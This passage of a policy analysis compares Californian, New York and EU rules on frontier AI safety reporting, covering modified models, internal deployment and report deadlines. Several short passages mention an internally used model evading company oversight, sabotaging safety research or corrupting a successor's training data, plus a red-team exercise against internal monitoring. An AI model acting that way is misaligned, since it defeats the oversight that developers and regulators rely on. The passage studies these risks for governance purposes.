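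That problem applies to any model near the threshold, because California does not require developers to publish the amount of computing they used. A company can conclude that its model is below the threshold and say nothing. In the EU, a developer that notifies the Commission about a model above the threshold should give its computing estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it. The notice is not public, but it gives a regulator a number to check.

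A company cannot stay below the American threshold by splitting its training into stages, because later training counts too. The wording is less clear about distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The legislators did not mention the computing that went into the larger model, so a developer could argue that it does not count and that the smaller model is not a frontier model, even if it has much of a frontier model's ability.

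#### Substantially modified versions

When a developer updates a model, California requires a new transparency report only if the result is a "substantially modified version". The legislature did not define the phrase, but it required large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require disclosure. New York copied this approach. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report on substantially modified models, but they do not have to explain how they interpret the phrase because they are not required to publish a framework.

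A large developer is not completely free to interpret the phrase as it likes. It must follow its own framework, and if it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company that promised a new report after any major round of retraining could not quietly drop that promise to avoid reporting on a particular model. The state could also argue that a framework interprets the phrase too much in the developer's favour, because the legislature asked developers to describe how they apply the phrase but did not give them the power to define it. Until a court or regulator considers the point, though, each company's own interpretation will largely determine when it reports. Google made this kind of judgement when it decided that its early 2026 upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think needed no new assessment.

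Which earlier version a developer compares an update with can matter more than the size of the change. Suppose a developer decides that an improvement of less than 10% on its tests is not substantial, and it releases five updates that each score 8% higher than the one before. If it compares each update with the previous one, it never has to issue a new report, although the fifth update scores 47% higher than the original. If it compares each update with the last version it reported on, it has to issue a new report at the second update. Neither state specifies which comparison a developer should make.

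Some developers had chosen a baseline for their own testing before the laws took effect. For most of 2025, Anthropic's policy was to compare a new model with earlier ones that had been fully assessed. It ran another full assessment if the new model had at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or if six months' worth of smaller improvements had built up. The second condition would cover the series of 8% updates if it went on long enough. These rules governed when Anthropic tested a model, not when it published anything.

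The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in July 2026, would add the missing definition of a substantial modification to federal law. It keeps California's meaning of "deploy" and defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if that change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also includes the first two, and in substance the third, among changes that could call for a new assessment.

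Obernolte's definition would close the gap over weights that a developer publishes after an earlier release, but it may open another over further training, which is how most updates make a model more capable. All of his examples concern how a company offers a model, and none concerns training. The definition is also partly circular, since a change counts only if it makes a new assessment necessary, and somebody has to decide when it does. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set criteria, and what the definition covers would depend largely on whether those criteria included retraining and named a baseline.

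#### One model with many versions

In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and everything the developer does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a developer's own modifications could create a new model, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025), but the final version dropped that rule.

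A company could therefore sell several products under different names, each better than the last, and place only one model on the EU market. This mainly changes when the developer's duty applies rather than removing it, because the developer must keep assessing the model's risks and updating its documentation for as long as the model is in use.

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must revise its Model Report when it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons can include more training, new tools, or letting the model use more computing power when it answers. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to offer the changed version in the EU, it must first complete a full risk assessment and update the report. With a few exceptions, it must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months,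 so a series of small updates that each seem harmless cannot postpone a new report indefinitely.

#### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code also has a lighter regime for models that pose no more danger than one the developer has already dealt with. The developer picks a "safe reference model" and compares the new model with it, one risk at a time. To qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

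1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the danger.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the danger.

A developer might use this regime for a smaller and cheaper version of its flagship model. If the small model scored at or below the flagship on every test and had the same safeguards, the developer would not have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. It also would not have to make the six-monthly updates or publish a summary of its Model Report. It would still have to give the full report to the EU AI Office and justify in it the comparison with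 the flagship. The public might therefore learn nothing about the model's risks, though the regulator could still question the developer's reasoning.

Developers have more leeway in choosing the reference model than in making the comparison. Normally a reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment. But a model that reached the market before the EU published this part of the Code, in July 2025, can qualify without ever being assessed under the Code. The developer must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore excuse a new model by comparing it with an old one that it had tested only lightly. This route will matter less each year for flagship models, since they soon outscore anything from early 2025. It could remain useful for small, cheap models, which may have more users.

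If a reference model later loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a danger the developer had missed, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped. In the meantime, it can keep selling the exempted model even though the comparison that justified the exemption no longer holds.

### Reasons to leave developers some room

The AI Office's Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 working days to test fully for most serious risks. If a company had to repeat that work for every update, a repair to a newly discovered safety flaw would reach users about four weeks late. The company might also save its improvements for a few large releases, which are harder to test and riskier to get wrong than a series of small ones. Readers might have to find the one important change among dozens of nearly identical reports.

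Heidecke's argument for GPT-4.1 also has some merit. A less capable model adds little catastrophic risk when the same company already sells a stronger one to the same people, and testing the weaker model leaves less time to test the next flagship. But the argument works only if the two models have similar safeguards and are made available in similar ways. If customers can fine-tune or download the weaker model, they may be able to do more harm with it than with a stronger model that the developer monitors closely.

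The exception for evaluators is the easiest to defend. Without it, a developer in California would have to publish a report before an outside tester could begin work, and the report could not contain that tester's findings. Some companies would probably use fewer outside testers as a result. The exception does little harm if regulators limit it to people whose main job is to build or examine the model.

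The other exemptions are more troubling because developers apply them to themselves and, in the United States, do not have to tell anyone. When no report appears, the public cannot tell whether the company judged the update minor, decided the model fell below the computing threshold or ignored the law. The EU's rule that a developer must justify a "similarly safe" claim is better, though it would be more useful if the public could read the justification. OpenAI could have satisfied such a rule for GPT-4.1 with a page or two that named the stronger model, gave both models' scores on the same dangerous-capability tests and listed any differences in their safeguards.

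## Models used inside the company that made them

Most legal definitions of deployment depend on outsiders having access to a model, so they don't cover the period when only the company's own staff can use it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could. The gap seems shorter now. METR examined four companies early in 2026 and found that their best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average.

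In the meantime, companies use these models to write code and help develop new models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code (cited in Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). OpenAI's researchers used the company's coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it built on its Gemini models, to make the training of those models more efficient. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern".

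A model used inside the company that made it can have access that no customer would get, and may be able to read and change the company's code or start training runs. Staff sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with any request. Employees are easier to hold to account than anonymous customers, so misuse may be less likely inside the company. But if the model had harmful tendencies, or an intruder had tampered with it, it could distort safety research or corrupt the data used to train its successor. The developer might then release the successor with a safety report that didn't mention the older model.

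### Two definitions of internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use almost the same definition but add that the system must be working, not still under construction. By this definition, a model is no longer internally deployed once the company sells it, even if it keeps doing the same job inside the company with the same access.

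Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", which materially shape the company's research, development or operating infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can use the model too. They list AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core systems on which the company builds and runs its models.

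| Model and its work | Exclusive use | Privileged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that writes training code | Counts | Counts |
| Publicly sold model that writes training code | Does not count | Counts |
| Unreleased model that drafts contracts for the legal department | Counts | Does not count |
| Unreleased model that nobody is using yet | Does not count | Does not count |

The privileged-task definition suits the danger of sabotage better, because selling a model to the public does not change what it can do to the company's own systems. But the definition leaves out some troubling uses. Kwon and Casper worry, for instance, about a company using a powerful model to study its users' private behaviour and keep them on its platform longer, which is not obviously a privileged task.

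Exclusive use matters more when the concern is hidden ability, because outsiders cannot test a model they have no access to and may not know how much damage a thief could do with it. Charnock and colleagues accept that these risks are real but would treat "unreleased models" as a separate problem, which is reasonable as long as someone addresses it. Neither definition covers an unreleased model that sits unused on a server, even though it can still be stolen.

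### Confidential summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53 imposes duties on large frontier developers for any "internal use" of their frontier models, regardless of who else has access to the models or what they are used for. Smaller frontier developers have no such duties, even if they have trained equally powerful models.

A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under AGORA's copy of the law, the developer can instead choose another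 "reasonable schedule" and communicate it in writing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists these summaries beside incident reports.

The public never sees the summaries that developers send to the office. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The annual public report that the office must produce from 2027 covers safety incidents, not internal use. An earlier version of the bill included risk assessments of internally used models in its public disclosure requirements, but a later amendment removed them, according to a California Legislature analysis. The law took effect in January 2026, so a developer on the standard schedule should have sent about three summaries by now, but outsiders have no way to check.

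New York will impose the same duties from January 2027, with a few changes that favour the regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer can depart from the three-month schedule only if the new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. That office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's law mentions passing on incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries. The New York act may contain a drafting error on secrecy, because the clause that exempts internal-use reports from freedom-of-information requests refers to section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422.

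#### The phrase "use it extensively internally"

Both states also require a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long or how much the company uses the model, how deeply it connects the model to other systems, or how much it relies on the results. Suppose 5,000 employees use one model to tidy up their emails, while ten researchers run another around the clock to design training experiments. Only the email model would meet a test based on number of users, and only the research model would meet one based on influence on future models.

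The phrase governs only the review that comes before a decision to use a model widely, although Kwon and Casper treat it as the threshold for the states' internal-use duties in general. The summaries due every three months and the duty to manage internal risk apply to any internal use, however limited. A developer that called its use limited could therefore skip the advance review, but it would still have to include the model in its assessments.

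The words "any assessment" may be a bigger problem, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and neither state sets a minimum number. It cannot stop assessing altogether, because it must describe its process in a published framework and then follow it. But it could commit to only one internal assessment a year in that framework, and then it might have nothing to send in the other three quarters.

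### Two readings of the EU's AI Act

The EU has no separate rule for internal use, so coverage depends on the AI Act's general terms. The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is a model plus the other parts that make it usable, such as an interface. A company comes under the Act if it places a model or system on the market, or if it puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

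Pistillo, who favours the broader reading, argues that a company puts a system into service when it gives an internal coding assistant to staff in an EU office. On this reading, the model inside comes under the Act through recital 97, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles. When a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). Since a bare model can do little without tools and an interface, this reading would cover nearly every frontier model that staff use. The developer would have the same duties as if it had begun selling the model.

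Pistillo also argues that legislators are unlikely to have wanted the Act to cover internally used systems but not internally used general-purpose models, because it would then apply to a narrow internal tool and exempt the company's most capable model.

The narrower reading relies on the text of the Act's articles. Article 2 applies the Act to systems that a company puts into service, but it mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. The Act's exclusion for research and prototyping before a model reaches the market also supports this reading. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, as Pistillo himself notes when discussing a different recital.

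Recital 97 also makes an exception for "purely internal processes", unless the process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The European Commission's example of a model kept in-house follows these limits. A model that designs experiments for a product two years away probably still qualifies for the exception, so the Commission's guidance does not clearly cover an internal research assistant.

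Under the recital's next sentence, however, the Act's relevant duties should "always" apply to models that pose systemic risk. If "always" overrides the exception, a company cannot avoid those duties by using a frontier model only internally. If the sentence merely confirms that models already covered by the Act have extra duties, the exception still stands. The first reading better explains the word "always" and the sentence's position directly after the exception. But a developer is unlikely to accept that reading, because the articles give it a respectable defence and no court has ruled on the question.

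#### The exemption for scientific research

Even on the broader reading, the Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. A developer might argue that AI research is science, but Pistillo considers the exemption narrow because the Act treats "product-oriented" research separately. He distinguishes the two by borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a model with a hidden goal to see whether auditors can find it would be scientific, while using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently would not. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale and a learning method that begins as pure research may end up in the next product.

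A company that gave its model only to staff in California would not be using it "in the Union", but another clause covers systems outside the EU if people in the EU use their output. Sending the model's research results to a European office might meet that condition.

The broader reading could require a developer that has signed the Code of Practice to send the AI Office a Model Report when its staff start using a model, rather than when customers do. On the narrower reading, the AI Office learns about internal use mostly after it has happened. Once a model is on the market, its Model Report must describe how the developer has used it, including to build or evaluate other models.

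### Gaps in scope, timing and information

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these rules into three gaps. The disputes over "extensively" and recital 97 belong to the gap in scope, where a company cannot be sure, or chooses to remain unsure, whether a rule applies. Another example they give is the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Its ban applies only to systems that leave the developer's custody, so a company that kept a powerful model in-house could refuse the request without triggering the ban.

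Kwon and Casper call the gap in timing "static compliance". It arises because regulators tend to assess a product as it stands on a particular day. An internal model has no customers who need a stable version, so its developer can change it every day. In their example, a developer assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. Suppose each working day's training makes the model 1% better at the company's research tasks, and the developer regards any change below 5% as minor. Each day's change is minor, but after 20 working days the model is 22% better. Suppose engineers have also let it edit code that it could previously only read. By March, the model is more capable and has more access than the one assessed in January, and the developer has not had to tell anyone.

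Kwon and Casper attribute the problem to the developer's freedom to decide which changes are material. In California the problem extends beyond that freedom, because the rule on substantially modified models applies only when the developer deploys the new version to outsiders. The developer therefore doesn't have to report an internal change of any size before the next summary, unless the change leads to a safety incident.

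Three months between summaries is also a long time compared with the lead METR measured. A developer that sends its summary on 31 March and starts using a new model internally on 1 April may not have to send another until 30 June. If it releases the model after two months, the public can read the transparency report before the state receives a summary of the risks from internal use. For a model like GPT-4, which was used internally for six months, the summaries would have given the state real warning.

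Regulators still lack information about internal models. A public model generates complaints, news stories and independent tests, but an internal one generates nothing that a regulator can see. Even officials who can demand documents need to know which ones to ask for. New York's register will list the large developers that operate there, but not the models they use. Both states also ask for summaries instead of the underlying test results, so officials have little to check a company's account against. By comparison, the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at nuclear plants.

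Kwon and Casper describe several possible remedies but don't choose among them. Lawmakers could base duties on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That would target the danger well, but regulators would have to rely on the company's own account. A limit on the total computing a company uses to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might cover harmless bulk work and miss a dangerous model that staff use sparingly. Continuous records open to inspection would deal best with daily changes, if the state could hire people able to understand the records.

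### What developers could report

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what a useful report would contain. They propose disclosures in four categories:

- Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones, how they score on tests relevant to AI research, and what share of its internal computing they use.
- Under usage, it would list the models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work people review.
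- Under safety mitigations, it would describe its safeguards, how it has tested them, and how the models score on tests for harmful tendencies.
- Under governance, it would state which uses it forbids, who has access, how staff can report problems, and how often it reviews its rules.

Because a full report would be a burden, they pick out four questions to answer first:

1. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how does it plan to respond?
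2. How do its internal models' abilities differ, in broad terms, from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and by what method?

The question about human review is probably the most valuable of the four, because its answer is a number that readers can follow over time and is the hardest to present misleadingly. If the proportion reviewed by people fell from 90% to 40% in a year, outsiders would learn that people were giving up control of the process, even if the rest of the report was reassuring. But Charnock and colleagues suggest that this figure may belong in private reports to regulators, since publishing it could expose weak points in a company's oversight.

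They would have developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The 90-day limit adds little to California's schedule, so the improvement comes from requiring reports after significant changes. That requirement needs a definition of "significant", and they discuss one from a 2026 proposal by Delaney and colleagues, under which a developer updates its report when a change invalidates its published safety case (its argument that the model is safe to use). They would also count any new use of a model for privileged tasks as significant. In the February example, the developer would have to report when it first let the model edit the company's code. The daily 1% gains would require a report only if the safety case depended on the model staying below a certain level of ability.

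#### The costs of reporting

Public figures showing a sudden shift of computing towards internal models could reveal a new project to competitors, which might push them to speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues would send such figures only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They would also restrict details of monitoring, because an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit them. These limits are sensible, and developers can still describe their general safeguards publicly. OpenAI has already published a description of how it monitors its internal coding agents.

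They do not estimate the staff time required, but they expect most of it to be needed at the start, when a company has to draw up an inventory of its internal models. If the company does not already know which models are working on its systems, it arguably needs the inventory more than the regulator does.

A more serious difficulty is that a duty to disclose may discourage a company from looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this. The words "any assessment" in the state laws make it worse, because a developer that assesses less has less to report. Confidential reporting reduces the company's embarrassment but not the risk that a regulator will object. Requiring a minimum number of assessments would help more than further secrecy.

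They also concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but they think developers have weak incentives to mislead because published frameworks create a written record. That seems optimistic, since a record deters false statements only if someone can later compare it with what happened, and for internal models that usually requires access to the company.

### Company practice in 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Charnock and colleagues describe the report as the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across several companies. Its estimate of a two-month lead could not have come from any single company's safety report. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could decline a future request.

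Outsiders with access can also test whether safeguards work. In a separate exercise, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. A written description of the safeguards would probably not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

Some companies have begun to set conditions for internal release. Before Anthropic let its staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely, it set aside 24 hours to test the model for harmful tendencies. This went beyond what American law specifically requires, but a day is much shorter than the 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for evaluators. Anthropic has also reported that staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development, so the version they used at the end may have differed from the one Anthropic tested in those 24 hours.

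In November 2026 Anthropic added a longer delay. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. That use is the most likely to speed up the next model, and the delay gives testers two weeks to find problems before it begins. But capabilities research is only one of the privileged tasks Charnock and colleagues list. A model that generates training data or evaluates other models could also do lasting damage in its first two weeks.

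According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases. Kwon and Casper argued that an internal model may move gradually from experiment to everyday use without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. OpenAI's review before staff use creates such a moment, and a law could require a report to the regulator on the same day.

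## When the safety report is due and what it must contain

Once a developer gives outsiders access to a new frontier model, it must publish information about the model and can no longer just send the state a confidential summary. California requires this by the day of deployment, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code of Practice send the regulator a far more detailed report around deployment, but the public may get only a summary, and the Code sets no deadline for publishing it.

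### The public report in California and New York

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to put a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a model, according to AGORA's copy of the law. New York's legislators reused that phrase in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, and copied the required contents almost word for word. In both states the report must give:

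1. the developer's website;
2. a way for people to contact the developer;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold can stop there. Its whole report could fit on half a page, and readers would not learn whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or whether anybody had checked. Large frontier developers must add summaries of:

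1. the assessments of catastrophic risk they carried out under their safety frameworks;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
4. anything else they did to follow the framework for this model.

These summaries can be short too. After a biological weapons test like the one described near the start, a developer could write one sentence saying that it tested whether the model helps novices plan a dangerous procedure, and that the gain stayed below the developer's limit. That would arguably summarise both the assessment and its result. Neither state requires the date of the test or the details a reader would need to judge it, such as the size of the groups.

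Large developers often publish much more than the law requires. A company satisfies both states if it includes the required information in a longer document such as a system card, so most could continue their current practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers health advice, false statements and attempts to get the model to break its rules, and its assessment of the most severe dangers starts on page 71. *Model Cards*, Free Systems' index of 28 such documents, lists the card's length as about 28,000 words. Only a small part of the card addresses the requirements of SB 53, whose four summaries cover only catastrophic risk. The legislature encouraged developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but did not require it, so a company could drop most of its card and still include every required item.

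Neither state defines "concurrently". If a developer opens a model to customers at nine in the morning and posts the report at five, it has published on the same day, but many people will have used the model first. The better reading is that the report must be online when the first outsider gets access, because the legislators gave developers 30 days to publish a changed safety framework but included no grace period for this report.

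That 30-day period also creates a small gap. If a company changes its framework on 1 March and releases a model under the new version the same day, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments at once, but it seems to have until 31 March to publish the framework it used for them. Until then, readers could see that the model had stayed below the company's limits without knowing what the new limits were. A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year, but it has to change it only "as appropriate".

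In New York, a large developer also cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the statement lists business names, addresses, certain owners and contacts for official inquiries. It contains nothing about the model's safety. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the company changes hands or the information changes materially.

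A developer can also set itself an earlier deadline. If a large developer put one in its safety framework, California could enforce it. A cautious company can therefore make an enforceable promise, but every company also has a reason to avoid precise dates. Google DeepMind's framework page gives no precise dates.

### The Model Report in the EU

A developer that has signed the EU AI Office's Code of Practice must give the Office access to its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. An official should be able to use the report to check the developer's reasoning. The report starts with how the model was built, how it differs from the company's other models and how it is supposed to behave, including the standing instructions it receives before any user input. The developer must then justify in detail its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, say how much margin for error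 it allowed, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The developer must also provide all the test results that bear on the model's systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test and what it did to draw out the model's full ability, since a weak test can give a capable model a low score. Where possible, it must compare the model's performance with people's. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. In the biological weapons example, an official could read five of the exchanges between novices and the model to check whether it was refusing to help, which someone reading a summary on a Californian website cannot do.

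Developers must also describe their safeguards, the weaknesses in those safeguards, and their plans for developing the model over the next six months. Most of the report covers the existing model, but the plans give the AI Office some warning of what the next version may be able to do. Smaller companies may go into less detail.

#### Late delivery and the interim report

A developer can send the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith. It must still provide an interim report "without delay", with its justification for releasing the model, how it reached that decision, and anything about the model that changes AI risk more broadly, such as a new training technique. The developer can leave the test results and random examples for the full report.

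The AI Office may therefore have a company's reasons for thinking its model is safe, but not the evidence, for three weeks while people in Europe are already using the model. Only the report can be late. The company must still finish its risk assessment and find the risks acceptable before release, so a developer that used the extra weeks to run its main tests would be misusing the provision. An official with only the interim report would have trouble telling whether a developer had done this, which is presumably why the option depends on good faith.

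#### Updates

Besides changes to the model, a serious incident, a near miss or a better test that casts doubt on the old results can oblige a developer to update its report. The developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then give the AI Office access within five business days of the update being "confirmed", which the Code defines as having the approvals required by the company's own procedures. The five-day limit is strict, but the company largely decides when it begins, so slow internal approval could delay an update for weeks without breaching the limit. For deliberate changes, however, the company must finish the update before it offers the changed version in the EU.

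A developer can skip the six-monthly update on its most capable models if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The second exception is sensible but relies on a forecast. A company that expects to launch a successor in three weeks may take three months, and the Code does not say how soon it must then send the skipped update.

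#### What the public and other firms receive

Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the Code sets no deadline for it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, praised the Code's risk management as more rigorous than industry practice but concluded that the narrow conditions for publication significantly reduce public scrutiny. Europeans who want to read about a new model on launch day may therefore depend on California's law, under which companies post reports on their websites for anyone to read.

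Firms that build products on a model have somewhat better access to information about it. A signatory must publish contact details when it places a model on the market. If one of these firms requests documentation it needs, the signatory must normally answer within 14 days.

These dates bind only companies that have signed. In July 2025, CSET noted that Meta had refused to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support. Meta can comply with the AI Act in its own way, which need not include a report by launch day or an update every six months.

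### A launch on Monday 1 March 2027

To compare the rules by date, suppose a large frontier developer that has signed the Code plans to release a new flagship model in California, New York and the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. It wants to give its evaluators the 20 business days the Code suggests for most serious risks.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | Evaluators start testing |
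| Friday 26 February | The 20th business day of testing ends |
| Monday 1 March | The model launches. The public report is due in both states, and the AI Office receives the full Model Report or an interim one |
| Monday 22 March | Last day for the full Model Report if the developer delayed it by 15 business days |
| Wednesday 1 September | The six-month update is due in the EU, unless an exception applies |

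This schedule leaves only a weekend between the end of testing and the launch. If the developer's American staff take the Presidents' Day holiday on 15 February, the 20th day of testing falls on launch day. The 20 days are supposed to cover designing, fixing and running the tests and analysing the results, but the developer also needs time to write the report and decide whether to release the model, so a careful company would begin in January.

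The developer would also need a nearly finished model on 1 February. Developers often keep training until shortly before release, and a change made on 20 February could invalidate tests from the first week. The developer could repeat the affected tests, postpone the launch, or release the model with results from an earlier version and tell readers it had done so. The state laws would not require this disclosure.

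A preview could bring all the deadlines forward. Suppose the developer opens the model on 15 February to 30 customers, who use it for their own work. This counts as deployment in California, so the public report is due that day, after only ten business days of testing. If any of the customers are in the EU, the Model Report is probably due that day too, or the interim version that day and the full report by 8 March. Calling the model unfinished would not change these deadlines, but the developer could postpone the preview or start its tests earlier.

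If an incident in May undermined its case for the model's safety, the developer would prepare an update without waiting for September. If its risk committee approved the update on Monday 7 June, the developer would have to get it to the AI Office by Monday 14 June.

The September date is debatable, because a developer that used the full delay in March might count six months from 22 March and send its update on 22 September. But the Code grants the extra 15 days for delivering a report and does not state that later deadlines move with it, so 1 September is the safer date. If the developer was about to launch a more capable successor on 20 September, it could skip the update. The developer has no deadline during the year for giving the European public anything.

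### Release and report dates in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so publishing a safety report on time is now a legal requirement for some models, whereas last year it depended on whether the company had promised to do so. The table compares the release dates of 13 models or groups of models with the publication dates of their safety reports. It includes eight launches for which at least one date is certain to the day, and the most recent model that Free Systems lists for each of five other developers. These five include the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are known for models with downloadable weights. Free Systems dates each entry only to the month. Five of the 13 rows cover OpenAI models from September or later, so the sample is far from random.

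Where the table gives a specific day for a report, the date comes from the developer's own documents. These include Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and four from OpenAI besides the GPT-6 Astra card: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The release dates come from press coverage by Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77* (for GPT-5.6), Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Digital Journal in *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut* (2026), and Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. A dash means the date is unconfirmed, not that the report was late or missing.

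| Developer and model | Release | Safety report | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | 9 July to the public, after a limited preview | July | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, to selected organisations | 3 September | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 22 September | – |
| OpenAI, updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna | – | 7 October | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra | – | 26 October | – |
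| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind-6 (approved users) | – | 30 October | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 17 November | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | September | – |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.3 | – | September | – |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | – | August | – |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | – | July | – |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek V4-Pro | – | August | – |

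Only two rows, both for OpenAI, give an exact gap between a model's release and its report. They show that a company can publish a long report on the day it releases its best model, but not that the industry usually does. A gap of zero days also doesn't show whether the report was online before the first customer used the model. A late or missing report is not by itself evidence of a breach, because a model may fall below California's computing threshold, and New York's law was not yet in force.

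OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access "over the coming days". The system card is dated the day of the limited release, so most customers could read it before they could use the model, unlike Google's free users in 2025. Early disclosure also mattered more here because, according to Axios, Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems.

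The right starting date for GPT-5.6 is less obvious. Hiscott and colleagues reported that OpenAI first limited the model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed, and opened it to the public on 9 July. If the partners' main job was to evaluate the model, the preview was not a deployment and California's deadline was 9 July. If they mainly used it for their own work, the deadline was the first day of the preview. A table that counts only from public release could show no delay for a report that had been due weeks earlier.

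A table of dates cannot show which versions of a model a safety report covers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it published a system card alongside it, but the card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking and not GPT-5.4 Pro. The report was prompt, but someone choosing whether to use GPT-5.4 Pro would have found that it was about a different version.

### Whether the report should come out at release

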